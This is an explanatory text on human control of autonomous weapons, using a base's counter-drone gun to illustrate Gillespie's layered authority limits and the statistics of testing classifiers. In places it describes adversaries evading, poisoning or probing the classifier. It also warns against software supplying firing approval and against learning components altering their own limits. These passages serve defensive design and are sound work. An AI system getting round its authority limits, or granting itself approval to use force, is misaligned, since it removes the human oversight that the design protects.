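An enquiry can follow a decision up the chain only if every node has one superior. Gillespie takes his structure from the 4D/Real-time Control System (4D/RCS), a design for military vehicle control software that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology prepared for the Army Research Laboratory. Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002) modelled it on the military chain of command.

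The higher a node is in the hierarchy, the larger the things it deals with and the more slowly it works. In an example from Albus and colleagues, a node that controls the motors of one mechanism plans 50 milliseconds ahead and replans every 5 milliseconds. The node for a whole vehicle plans a minute ahead, the node for a platoon an hour, and the node for a battalion a day. No node has to handle both a wide area and fine detail. Since people and machines can both serve as nodes, an army can replace one with the other without changing how the nodes are arranged.

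A node has four functions and shares a store of knowledge:

- Sensory processing turns signals into objects and events, such as a moving object at 3 kilometres.
- The world model holds the node's best estimate of its surroundings and predicts what each possible action would lead to.
- Value judgement scores those predictions and ranks the options.
- The behaviour generator turns the chosen option into action or into tasks for the nodes below.
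- The knowledge database holds maps, objects and rules. In Gillespie's version, all nodes at one level share it.

Commands and status reports travel only between a node and its direct superior or subordinates, while information can travel between any two nodes. The base's gun could therefore receive a warning from a neighbouring radar, but the radar could not order it to fire. A commander can also move a node to a different superior during an operation. Albus and colleagues describe a group of unmanned aircraft that passes from an airfield controller to a route controller and then to an attack controller. An enquiry would need to know which controller was in charge at the time.

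Because vehicles lose radio contact, each one in the original design carries what Albus and colleagues call a surrogate chain of command, software that estimates what its superiors would order. This is sensible for choosing a route, but using it to authorize firing would undermine the limits on the vehicle's authority, because the software would supply the approval that a person was supposed to give. The base's staff should prohibit that use, so that losing contact with the supervisor is never treated as her consent.

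### The check before each action

When a node receives a task, Gillespie has it work through these steps:

1. Check that the task is within the node's authorised power.
2. Draw up one or more plans and compare them with the current state of the world.
3. Predict the consequences of each plan.
4. Rank the plans that remain against the criteria for success.
5. Check the highest-ranked plan against the authorised power.
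6. If the plan passes, act on it and send tasks to the nodes below. If it fails, check the next plan.
7. If no plan passes, go into a fail-safe state and inform the superior node.

The superior then runs the same procedure with its own knowledge and limits. A problem that no machine may solve eventually reaches the person in charge.

Let O be the set of options that the node has found, and A the set of actions within its authorised power. The node takes the highest-ranked option that belongs to both sets (O ∩ A). If O ∩ A is empty, it fails safe and refers the problem upward. A high rank can never move an option into A. This limit is an important addition to the older design, in which Albus and colleagues define an appropriate action as the one most likely to achieve the mission's goals. A gun that followed that definition alone might shoot at every doubtful object, since each one could be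 an attacker.

The first and fifth steps catch different errors. The gun may pass the first check because it has permission to attack a particular drone, but the fifth step would stop it from firing if the only shot that would hit the drone would cross the barracks.

Gillespie illustrates the procedure with a robot that looks after an elderly person at home. The robot may offer an approved medicine but may not force the person to take it, which would be assault. If the person refuses, the robot offers it again five minutes later. After several refusals it alerts someone outside the home, because the problem now needs a human medical judgement.

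"Fail-safe" needs a separate definition for each machine. The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), a post by the safety engineer John McDermid, distinguishes systems that can switch themselves off from those that must keep running until they reach a state of minimum risk. A stock exchange can suspend trading in a share at once. A self-driving car must first pull over, and a ship may need several days to reach port. The base's gun can cease fire immediately, which protects anyone flying nearby but exposes the people it defends. It should therefore hold fire but keep tracking objects and alerting the crew.

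### Limits for the base's gun

The base's staff put a software node, the engagement manager, above the nodes for tracking, identification and firing. The engagement manager reports to the supervisor, and she reports to the base commander. The identification node gives each object a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its appearance and flight resemble those of a hostile drone. For a raid night, the staff write these limits:

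| Node | May do without referring | Must refer | Fail-safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Start, continue and end tracks, and point the camera | Two objects that cross and that it can no longer tell apart | Mark both objects "unknown" |
| Identification | Label an object hostile at 0.95 or above unless the supervisor vetoes within ten seconds, label it harmless at 0.05 or below, and take one further ten-second look | Any object still between the two scores after the second look | Label the object "unknown" |
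| Firing | Fire up to two bursts of 20 rounds at an object labelled hostile, within 1,500 metres and only over the heath, unless the supervisor vetoes | A third burst, or any shot outside the range or the heath | Hold fire and point the barrel at the heath |

In the quiet month, the supervisor has to approve every hostile label and every shot. The other limits stay the same.

Suppose a quadcopter appears on a raid night, 3 kilometres and one minute's flight from the base. The tracking node starts a track and points the camera. Both the enemy and local surveyors fly this common model, and the identification node scores it at 0.70. Value judgement ranks "label it hostile" first, because an armed drone that gets through would do the most damage. The final check rejects that option because the score is below 0.95. The next option, a second look, passes.

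After ten seconds, the drone is 2,500 metres away and the score has risen to 0.80. The identification node is still not allowed to label the drone hostile, and it has used its one extra look. It labels the drone "unknown", which prevents the firing node from treating it as a target, and refers the case to the engagement manager. The engagement manager has a record that all the base's own drones are on the ground, which rules out one innocent explanation. The manager has no authority to change "unknown" to "hostile", so it passes the case to the supervisor with the picture, the score and the rejected options.

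She also has limits. The base is under "weapons tight", and the picture is not clear enough for a positive identification, so after ten seconds she calls the commander. The commander knows from the police that nobody has permission to fly a civilian drone that night, and can see that this one has turned towards the fuel store. The commander declares the drone hostile and orders the shot about 40 seconds after it first appeared, when it is roughly a kilometre away. The firing node runs its own check, finds the drone within range and over the heath, and fires one burst.

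If the drone turns out to have belonged to a surveyor, an enquiry can trace responsibility through the record. The commander is accountable for the order, the staff officer for the threshold of 0.95, and the supplier for the classifier that scored the drone at 0.80.

The referral helped because the commander had information that the computer lacked. The University of York post warns that a person whose only knowledge comes from the system may just click "OK" whenever it proposes an action. If the supervisor and the commander had seen only the same picture and the same score, the case would have gone up two more levels without anyone being better able to decide it. This caution also took time, since the chain used 40 of the 60 seconds on a single drone.

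### Machine learning and the final check

A system like this can hardly avoid machine learning, software that learns from examples, because nobody can write rules that recognise every drone in every light. Gillespie allows it in sensory processing, in the world model and, with more caution, in value judgement, where it would affect how the system weighs one outcome against another. An option that comes from a learning algorithm is ranked with the others, and the behaviour generator then checks the highest-ranked option against the node's limit. Gillespie concludes that machine learning can go into every part of a node except the behaviour generator.

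He worries that a component that keeps learning may change its behaviour without its superior taking the change into account. Suppose the base's tracking node learns to drop slow objects after a month of tracking gulls. The engagement manager would still assume that an empty screen meant nothing was approaching, and would get no warning of the first slow enemy drone. He has a similar concern about displays that adapt to their user, since one that learns which alerts the supervisor usually dismisses might hide the one she needs to accept responsibility for the shot.

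Gillespie makes an exception to his rule. The behaviour generator may include comparison tools developed with AI techniques, as long as thorough testing shows that they do not change after installation and are deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. This safeguard is weaker than it appears, because a frozen neural network will give the same wrong answer every time it receives the same unfamiliar picture, and nobody can list in advance all the pictures that would fool it. A check on whether the barrel points between two compass bearings is also deterministic, but an engineer can verify it for every possible angle. Wherever possible, the final check on anything that can kill should be one that engineers can verify for every input.

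The limit should also be out of reach of the software it restrains, because a learning component that could alter its own limit would in effect have none. Engineers should test that barrier as thoroughly as the component behind it. At the base, a steel stop on the turret would keep the gun pointing over the heath whatever the classifier's output. Software can count the rounds, but it should run on a separate processor where the classifier cannot alter it.

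How firm a limit is depends on the rule for changing it. Gillespie lets the next level up temporarily alter a node's limits if its own predictions allow. This is reasonable when the next level is a person, but if it is a machine, a mistaken prediction could widen the authority of every node beneath it. The base's staff therefore let the engagement manager tighten limits but not loosen them.

### Problems that limits leave unsolved

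Gillespie says the final check is effectively a test of whether an option's consequences are reasonable, and he admits that "reasonable" is a social and legal term, not an engineering one. At low levels of the hierarchy, engineers can usually replace it with a technical bound, such as a range or a number of rounds. At higher levels, the bounds are less definite. He expects lawyers, social scientists and engineers to need several iterations to turn them into fixed limits, and he thinks it unlikely that current learning software could do this in a way that would survive a legal challenge.

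The move from qualitative to quantitative criteria that he and West wanted in 2010 is therefore only partly possible. The limit of 20 rounds over the heath rests on an officer's judgement rather than on a formula for excessive harm to civilians. The officer looked at the heath, considered who might be on it and judged that 20 rounds would endanger almost nobody. The gun applies the limit without reassessing the heath, so the limit is only valid while the heath stays empty. If the local council opened a footpath across it, the limit would still be 20 rounds even though the officer's reasoning no longer held.

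Strict limits also create work for people. If the staff raised the threshold for a hostile label from 0.95 to 0.99, the identification node would make fewer mistakes by itself but refer more objects to a supervisor, who can handle at most six a minute. Gillespie writes that needless referrals must be rare if people are to keep trusting the system. He would have the system ask a person before acting only for defined types of critical action. The staff must still choose how to divide the errors between the machine and an overloaded human, and they need test results for both to choose well.

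A harder problem is that limits which are sensible individually can combine badly. Gillespie writes that the sum of the nodes' authorised powers restricts the behaviour of the whole system. This is true in that no node can act outside its own set, but the permitted actions can still add up to something nobody intended. The firing node is allowed to fire up to 40 rounds at one drone. If the magazine holds 600, it could be empty after 15 drones on a night when 50 arrive, even though every burst was within the limit. The staff can fix this by giving the engagement manager a limit on the total number of rounds.

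Other combinations are harder to spot. Suppose that a hostile drone and a friendly helicopter cross paths and the tracking node mistakenly swaps their tracks, so that the helicopter now carries the hostile label. If the identification node may keep a label for 30 seconds without rechecking it, and the firing node may attack anything labelled hostile, the gun could shoot at the helicopter without any node exceeding its authority. Umbrello describes systems as more than the sum of their parts when their parts produce new behaviour together, as they do here. The ten decisions in the engagement form 45 pairs, and engineers would need to examine each pair as well as each decision.

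Christian Enemark's *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, warns that giving AI more of a weapon's functions might reduce human control to a morally unacceptable level, even if people keep some of those functions. A staff that approves one modest new permission a month could reach that point without ever making a decision that looked important. Someone should review the whole set of permissions whenever any of them changes.

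The most serious weakness is that a limit on action does not correct errors in the world model. The behaviour generator uses the world model to predict the consequences of an action, then compares them with the node's authorised power. If the world model records an air ambulance as a hostile drone, the behaviour generator predicts that firing will destroy a hostile drone, and the shot passes the check. Gillespie names uncertain inputs and inaccurate world models as an underlying problem, and claims only that his approach helps to identify the uncertainties and limit their effects in specific cases. He supports it with worked designs, such as the robot carer and a planetary rover, not with trials of a weapon. For a pilot whose computer identifies targets, he lists reliable identification of targets, non-targets and civilian objects among the main unsolved issues.

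The base's staff can reduce the damage by separating limits that depend on the classifier from those that do not. Simple instruments can measure the bearing of the barrel, the number of rounds and the time since the last human approval, so limits on these hold even if the classifier is completely wrong about the target. A limit such as "Fire only at hostile drones" depends on the classifier's label and fails whenever the label is wrong. Rearranging the nodes will not make that label more accurate, so the staff have to find out how often it is right.

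## Testing how often the machine is right

There is usually a correct answer to whether a drone is hostile, even if nobody at the base knows it when the drone appears. Testers can fly mock enemy drones past the radar and camera, along with harmless objects, and compare the computer's labels with what they know about each one. Records from real operations are harder to use. If an unidentified drone turns back, nobody may ever learn whose it was, so a count of confirmed cases would leave out some of the computer's mistakes.

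The testers also need a rule for doubtful objects, which the computer refers to the supervisor instead of labelling. At the base, they count every object that scores below 0.95 as "not labelled hostile", so if the computer refers a hostile drone to the supervisor, they count it as a miss. This rule is harsh, but it measures what the computer can do without help.

### Miss rate, false alarm rate and precision

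The miss rate is the share of hostile drones that the computer fails to label hostile. Engineers also report recall, which is 1 minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the computer labels hostile. Precision is the share of objects labelled hostile that really are hostile.

Suppose the tests show a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1%. A hostile label is then wrong about one time in 100 on the raid night, but slightly more than half the time in the quiet month. A commander might wrongly conclude from the test results that the one-in-100 figure applies in both cases.

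| | Quiet month | Raid night |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile drones | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless objects | 990 | 50 |
| Hostile drones labelled hostile (95%) | 9.5 | 47.5 |
| Harmless objects labelled hostile (1%) | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 9.5 / 19.4 = 49% | 47.5 / 48 = 99% |

The fractions are averages over many such months and nights. The computer makes errors at the same rates in both columns, but in the quiet month it has 99 harmless objects to be wrong about for every hostile drone. If h is the share of objects that are hostile, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

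precision = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

The same result is easier to remember as odds. A hostile label multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by (1 − m)/f = 0.95/0.01 = 95. On the raid night, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 95 to 1. In the quiet month, they start at 1 to 99 and rise only to 95 to 99, slightly worse than even.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, hides this problem. The computer is 98.96% accurate in the quiet month and 97% accurate on the raid night, even though most of its hostile labels in the quiet month are wrong. A broken computer that never labelled anything hostile would be more accurate in the quiet month, at 99%. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives a more extreme example, a terrorism model that always predicts no attack and is 99.99999% accurate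 but useless.

### Different authority for the same machine

In the quiet month, a gun that fired at every object the computer labeled hostile would shoot at about ten harmless objects and nine or ten hostile drones. Requiring human approval would add little work that month, because the computer labels only about 19 objects hostile. On nights like the raid night, the gun would shoot at an average of one harmless object every two nights, while waiting for approval could let several drones reach the base each night. These figures support the staff's draft grades, which require human approval before firing in the quiet month and let the gun fire on the raid night unless a person vetoes it.

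These rates are not enough to judge the computer, because a false alarm rate counts mistaking a gull for a hostile drone the same as mistaking an air ambulance for one. High precision doesn't mean the base is safe either, since the computer misses an average of 2.5 hostile drones on the raid night, compared with 0.5 in the whole quiet month.

The calculation also depends on knowing which condition applies. Suppose the commander expects a raid and switches to the raid-night grades, but only one of the 100 objects that night is hostile. On average, the computer will label 0.95 hostile drones and 0.99 harmless objects as hostile. Precision is back to 49%, but the gun still has the authority that the staff justified with a precision of 99%. A bad intelligence forecast can therefore make a well-tested machine dangerous.

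The staff could instead raise the score required for a hostile label during the quiet month. Suppose this stricter threshold cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1% but raises the miss rate to 15%. Precision in the quiet month would rise from 49% to 90%, but the computer would miss one more drone. On the raid night, it would miss 7.5 drones instead of 2.5 with the same threshold, and precision could hardly improve. Testers usually plot this trade-off as a curve, with one point for each threshold.

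Developers sometimes combine precision and recall into a single number, such as the F1 score, which treats them as equally important. The Department of Defense warns in its AI guidebook that decision makers are rarely indifferent between two systems with the same F1 score. The people at the base would care which error a system made more often, because a miss endangers them and a false alarm endangers someone else.

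### How many trials are enough

The base commander might want evidence that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, precision in the quiet month would be about 91% if the miss rate stayed at 5%. The simplest test is to show the computer many harmless objects and accept it only if it makes no false alarms. The number of objects needed depends on the acceptable chance that a bad machine passes by luck.

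Suppose the true false alarm rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. The computer then has a 0.999 chance of handling one harmless object correctly, and a chance of 0.999ⁿ of handling n independent objects correctly in a row. For 95% confidence, the testers need this chance to be 5% or less:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The testers therefore need 2,995 trials without an error. A machine with a higher false alarm rate would be even less likely to complete them all without one. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is 3 divided by the rate the testers want to rule out, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials.

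The 95% means that a machine with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse will pass the test at most one time in 20. A machine that has passed does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how many bad machines suppliers submit.

Good machines often fail the test too. One with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. Even a machine ten times better than the limit fails about a quarter of the time. The testers can allow one false alarm, but then they need about 4,740 trials. They have to choose the rule before they start, because a team that adds trials after each disappointing result will eventually pass some machines by luck.

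Testers need to count misses separately. To show a miss rate below 5%, the machine must detect 59 hostile drones without a miss, and the base sees only ten in a quiet month. Rare harmless objects are a bigger problem. If the testers' 2,995 objects include just 20 helicopters, the machine could classify all 20 correctly and still have a false alarm rate as high as 14% for helicopters. The evidence may therefore be weakest for the most serious mistakes, unless the testers deliberately include more crewed aircraft than the base normally sees.

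### Why repeated trials count for less

The base tracks 990 harmless objects in a quiet month, so it would take about three such months to track 2,995. These would not be 2,995 independent trials, because many of the objects will be the same gulls over the same heath and the same few hobbyists flying the same drones. If the computer recognises one hobbyist's drone correctly on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday, so the second success adds little evidence.

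The derivation multiplied 0.999 by itself on the assumption that the trials were independent, meaning that the result of one gave no information about the next. Suppose instead that the testers fly 30 harmless drones 100 times each. If each drone always produced the same answer, the testers would have only 30 independent results, however many times they flew each drone.

Real trials usually fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe how alike the results for one object are by a correlation, ρ, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With k trials per object, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is:

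effective trials = total trials / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With 3,000 flights, 100 per drone and a modest correlation of 0.2, the effective number of trials is about 144. If none of those 144 trials produces a false alarm, the test shows only that the false alarm rate is below about 2%, a limit 20 times higher than the commander wanted. The formula is rough for errors this rare, but it shows why a test report should give the number of different objects, days and places as well as trials.

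Varying the test conditions is better for finding weaknesses than repeating the same test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that exact repetition gives some information about a system's variability but does not adequately describe how the system performs across its conditions of use.

The objects must be new to the developers as well. A classifier may do well on the pictures it was trained on and badly on others. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, testers keep an independent set of data that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. The set also has to include examples unlike the training data. If the base's supplier trained the computer on summer pictures, the testers could hold back pictures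 of drones over snow.

### Testing across the operating envelope

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which testers have shown a machine to be competent, including the place, time, weather, targets and interference. Average accuracy across the whole envelope can hide conditions in which the machine is dangerously inaccurate.

Suppose a tenth of the base's trials take place in fog. The computer has a false alarm rate of 0.5% in clear air and 5.5% in fog, which averages to 1%. With the quiet month's mix of objects and the same 5% miss rate, its precision is 66% in clear air but only 15% in fog. The staff would not know this if the report gave only the average. With separate figures, they could put fog outside the envelope, so that the computer loses its authority to label objects hostile when visibility drops.

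Dividing the envelope into parts quickly increases the number of trials needed. Three kinds of light, three kinds of weather, four directions of approach, and jamming that is either on or off make 72 combinations. Testing each combination 2,995 times would take 215,640 trials. The Department of Defense estimates in its autonomy guidebook that the conditions and scenarios facing an autonomous system could easily number in the billions or trillions.

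Testers therefore have to choose which combinations of conditions to test, and combinatorial testing is one systematic way to do so. At the base, 12 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of settings at least once, such as fog with jamming or dusk with an approach from the north. Testing them can reveal a fault that occurs when two conditions combine, but may miss one that appears only at dusk, in fog and under jamming. It also gives no precise error rate for any combination, so the method is better for finding faults than for proving that they are rare.

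Another method uses software to search a simulation for boundaries, where a small change in conditions causes a large change in the computer's output. For example, testers might find that the classifier works well until a drone drops below 30 metres and its radar echo merges with the ground's. They would then concentrate their live flights around 30 metres instead of spreading them evenly up to 500.

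Neither method helps with hazards that the testers never thought to include. The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case in which experts examined an uncrewed aircraft, controlled by a neural network, that had already been through the mandatory safety processes but had not yet begun its flight tests. The experts traced who or what controlled each action and how that control could go wrong. They found another 50 safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the machine, and the team made 49 changes to its test procedures. The case is evidence that counting errors works best after somebody has analysed how the whole system could cause harm.

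### Simulation and live trials

A simulator can run 200,000 engagements in less time than a crew needs to fly a few hundred. It can also simulate a crowded raid or a near miss with an airliner, which would be too dangerous to stage. However, 200,000 error-free trials establish an error rate only for simulated drones and gulls.

Simulation errors are a particular problem for machine learning. A trained classifier may respond to features of an image that a person would ignore, such as a slight regularity in the way the simulator draws wings, so a simulation that looks perfect to the supervisor could still produce the wrong error rate. Small mistakes in the timing of sensor signals can have a similar effect. The Department of Defense therefore describes the most faithful simulations as those that run the system's actual software in real time. The buyer has to secure the rights to that software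 in the contract.

The Defense Science Board recommended using simulation to explore thousands of cases, then live trials to check that simulated and real behaviour match in extreme cases across the system's range of performance. At the base, testers could fly 300 live engagements and reproduce each one in the simulator. They should compare the errors object by object. If the computer makes three errors in the live engagements and three in the simulator, but on different objects, the matching totals are probably a coincidence.

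A simulation that closely matches live test results can still be wrong about conditions that were not tested. Live tests cover few conditions, and a learning system's behaviour may change abruptly between them. The Department of Defense acknowledges that existing methods cannot validate a simulation where there are no live data and behaviour may be highly nonlinear. If a system has been tested under heavy jamming only in simulation, with no live trial in similar conditions, the result is a reason to arrange one but weak support for granting the system authority to fire.

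### When the battlefield differs from the test

The conditions at the base will change after the tests. The enemy may buy a new model of drone, snow may cover the heath, or a farmer nearby may start spraying crops from the air. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance "drift". They usually look for it by comparing recent sensor data, such as the sizes and speeds of objects the radar tracks, with the test data.

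This comparison is useful because it doesn't require correct answers, which may take weeks to establish or never arrive. It detects changes in the inputs, but it cannot measure the error rate. The arrival of migrating geese could set off the alarm even if the computer labels every goose correctly, while a small change to the shape of the enemy's drones might cause errors without setting it off. The staff should respond to a drift alarm by reducing the computer's authority until they have investigated. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

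An enemy also changes the conditions on purpose, and then an average error rate may be no guide at all. Suppose that the computer missed only the 5% of hostile drones in the tests that flew in slow circles like gulls. An enemy who discovered this would fly every drone that way, raising the miss rate to 100%. A different machine with the same 5% miss rate might miss drones at random, leaving the enemy no pattern to exploit.

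Testers therefore need to know how the errors are distributed, and somebody has to try to cause them. A red team, a group that plays the enemy, could change the drones' paint, shape and flight paths, jam the radar, or release balloons to draw fire. In its manual, the Department of Defense requires live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems to include evasion (deceiving the system in use), data poisoning (tampering with the data behind it), and attempts to extract information from the system. Extraction matters because an enemy who can query a classifier thousands of times can learn what it misses.

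The formula for 2,995 trials does not apply to red-team results, because it assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the machine will meet, while a red team looks for the worst case. If the team fails to deceive the computer in a month, the commander has learned only that the task is hard for that team with that budget. The enemy may have more time or a better idea. Against such an enemy, the commander can rely more on the steel stop on the gun's turret than on any error rate.

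### Confidence and calibration

The computer's score can help with doubtful objects only if it means what people think it means. A score is well calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of hostile objects, so that about 95 of every 100 objects scored 0.95 turn out to be hostile.

To check whether the computer's confidence scores are accurate, testers group objects by score and count how many in each group are hostile. If 200 objects have scores averaging 0.95, about 190 should be hostile. If only 150 are, the true share is 75% and the computer is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Testers can average these gaps across all groups, weighted by the number of objects in each, to get the expected calibration error. Engineers can often reduce this error by adjusting the scores to fit the test results, but the adjustment becomes less reliable the more later conditions differ from those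 in the test.

Testers have to measure error rates as well as calibration, because calibration alone does not make a computer useful. In the quiet month, 1% of the objects are hostile, so a computer that gave every object a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell a drone from a gull.

Calibration, like precision, depends on the mix of objects. Suppose the testers calibrated the score on equal numbers of hostile and harmless objects, which is the mix on the raid night. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1 that the object is hostile. In the quiet month, harmless objects outnumber hostile drones by 99 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of 16%. For a 95% probability in the quiet month, the score would have to be about 0.9995 on the scale calibrated for the raid night. This assumes that drones look the same in both conditions, and that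 gulls do too.

A supervisor who sees "0.95" in the quiet month will probably think the machine is almost certainly right. The software should correct the score for the expected mix of objects before displaying it, and the staff should record the mix they assumed.

### Referring the doubtful cases

A computer that refers doubtful objects to a person has three possible answers, so its test report needs more than a miss rate and a false alarm rate. Suppose the base's testers find the following:

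| | Labelled hostile | Referred to the supervisor | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile drones | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Harmless objects | 1% | 9% | 90% |

The 5% miss rate now looks less alarming, because the supervisor can catch most of those drones. Of the 50 hostile drones on the raid night, the computer refers an average of 2 to her and wrongly dismisses 0.5. It also refers 4.5 harmless objects. At ten seconds each, the 6.5 referrals take her about 65 seconds, which is manageable if they are spread over the night. In the quiet month she gets about 90 referrals, or three a day, almost all harmless.

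Referral does not catch objects that the computer labels wrongly with a high score. On the raid night, the computer still labels an average of 0.5 harmless objects hostile, and only the supervisor's veto can protect them. If the staff raised the threshold for a hostile label, the computer would refer more of these objects to her, but also more hostile drones.

The arrangement can fail in two ways when conditions change. In fog, more scores might fall in the middle of the range, so that the computer refers 40 objects a night to the supervisor instead of 6.5. If they arrived close together, she would need almost seven minutes to assess them, and many drones would reach the base before she finished. She would at least notice this failure, because her screen would fill up. The computer might instead give confident scores to objects unlike anything in its training, and she would get no warning.

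A test of referral must therefore include objects that the computer should not recognise. The testers could fly a homemade glider or a drone with an unusual number of rotors and count how often the computer refers it. A lucky correct label should not get full credit, because the next unfamiliar object may be an ambulance drone. The base can also add a separate check that compares each object with the training data and refers anything too different, whatever its score. The testers must measure that check's miss rate and false alarm rate separately, and an enemy can try to deceive it too.

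### American test rules and the missing pass mark

A Department of Defense manual requires test strategies for AI-enabled and autonomous systems to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and others suited to the system's mission. Testers must also make it possible to detect drift promptly and assess whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. The manual focuses on systems that learn from labelled examples, like the base's classifier, and does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward.

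Accuracy, precision and recall are not enough to decide how much authority a machine should have. Accuracy and precision depend on the mix of objects in the test, so a supplier could truthfully report a precision of 99% from a test set that was half hostile. The buyer could find the precision for the quiet month, when few objects are hostile, only by asking for the false alarm rate and recalculating. Every report should therefore give both the false alarm rate and the miss rate, separately for each important kind of object and each part of the operating envelope.

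The manual sets no general pass mark and refers instead to the "required performance metrics" that each programme defines when it sets its requirements. Separate metrics make sense because a universal 1% limit on false alarms would be lenient for a gun near an airport and needlessly strict for one on an empty sea, but this approach also lets a programme choose whatever figure its machine can reach. The AI model section of the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook advises programmes to document their tolerance for risk and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. It would be safer to do this before testing, when nobody yet knows which figures the machine can meet.

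The autonomy guidebook suggests comparing autonomous systems with the proficiency of trained operators, though it cautions that a relevant human standard may not exist. At the base, the testers could show the gunners the same objects under the same time limits. If the gunners had a false alarm rate of 3%, the computer's 1% would look good. The comparison is incomplete, however, because every gun with the same software would make the same mistake about the same helicopter on the same day, whereas gunners' mistakes vary.

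The guidebook also describes task-based certification, in which a system, like a trainee, is first allowed to do limited tasks and then more as evidence builds up. This fits well with a table of separate grades, since the base's computer could qualify to track objects after one set of trials but to identify them only much later.

Recent American policy puts more weight on speed. In a memorandum on counter-drone systems signed on 28 September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must use existing test results from other services and agencies to speed up approvals for commanders who face the same threat, and must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where testing points to low or manageable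 risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a reissue that November.

Reusing test results saves money and shortens delay, which matters because a base without a working gun may lose people to drones that the gun would have stopped. But sites that face the same threat may have different operating conditions. Correctly identifying enemy quadcopters over a desert range does not show that a gun can ignore gulls on a foggy coast. A coastal base could accept the desert result for the miss rate in clear weather and use its own trials to test how the gun handles local birds, hobbyists' drones and fog.

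The Pentagon is also changing how it chooses autonomous systems. In October 2026 the two officials leading Project Agincourt, its programme to speed up their adoption, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which ones it expands and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test available, but false alarms are harder to record than hits, because nobody may be able to examine the wreckage. In a competition, the winner's score is partly luck. Suppose 20 equally good machines, each with a true miss rate of 5%, face 100 hostile drones each. There is a 92% chance that at least one will miss two or fewer, an apparent miss rate of 2% or less. Testers should therefore measure the winner's error rates again on objects not used in the competition.

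## Testing judgements that have no agreed right answer

During a raid, a surveillance drone finds two people on the roof of a small block of flats, four kilometres from the base. A man in uniform is launching attack drones, and a teenager in ordinary clothes is bringing him batteries from the stairwell. The base's officers think between zero and eight civilians are inside. They could use an armed drone to hit the roof with a small warhead, wait, or send a patrol.

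A US colonel who fought in Afghanistan described a similar choice, which van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) retell in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. Taliban fighters were shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and the American soldiers did not know whether families were inside. They could destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. Van Diggelen and colleagues think the principles of distinction and proportionality offer little guidance in such a case.

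### Why the officers can disagree

Suppose two officers agree on every estimate, including that an attack would probably kill three civilians and stop drones that would otherwise probably kill two soldiers. One officer would attack and the other would wait, because they weigh those lives differently, and no measurement can show which of them is right. The outcome would not settle it either, because the law concerns the harm that the attacker expected. If the attack hit flats that turned out to be empty, the judgement might still have been wrong.

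Whether a precaution is feasible depends on how much danger the officers will accept to take it. If they watched the building for ten more minutes, they might learn who is inside, but the man could launch four more drones in that time. States commonly take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. That definition doesn't settle how many more launches the officers should risk to find out who is inside.

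If the man puts down his controller and raises his hands, only he knows whether he is surrendering. If the base kills him, nobody else will find out. Testers can hire actors, assign each one an intention, and score the machine's judgements against those intentions, but the score covers only the gestures the testers thought of.

The legal question is whether the teenager is taking a direct part in hostilities, because civilians lose their protection from attack only while they do so. Two lawyers could agree on exactly what he is doing and still disagree about whether carrying batteries up the stairs counts, and a better camera would not resolve that disagreement. One might treat carrying the batteries as part of each launch, while the other might compare it to delivering supplies to a depot.

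### Agreement with a panel of commanders

The base's testers could show the scene to ten experienced commanders and compare the machine's choice with theirs. Suppose six would attack and four would wait. A machine that followed the majority would agree with a randomly chosen commander 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen commanders would agree with each other only 47% of the time (21 of the 45 possible pairs). The machine's rate would be higher because it always gave the majority's answer. If the six had all overlooked the same danger, the machine would repeat their mistake.

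A panel is more useful when it is nearly unanimous. If all ten commanders on a panel would hold fire and the machine would attack, the testers have good reason to distrust the machine. A six-to-four split is a reason to refer the case to a person, and the test report should give the split rather than treat the majority's view as correct.

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, took up this problem in a programme called In the Moment, which aimed to match a machine's choices to those of trusted human decision-makers. Much of the work concerned triage, in which medics who cannot treat everyone at once decide whom to treat first. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) published one result in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, along with software.

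Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios around six traits, including fairness, risk aversion and a tendency to stick to protocol. Each choice in a scenario expressed a high or low level of a trait. Hu and colleagues described the trait to a language model and told it which level to aim for. Llama 2 13B, the best of the four small models tested, matched the target about half the time without these instructions. With them, it matched 80% of the high targets and 76% of the low ones.

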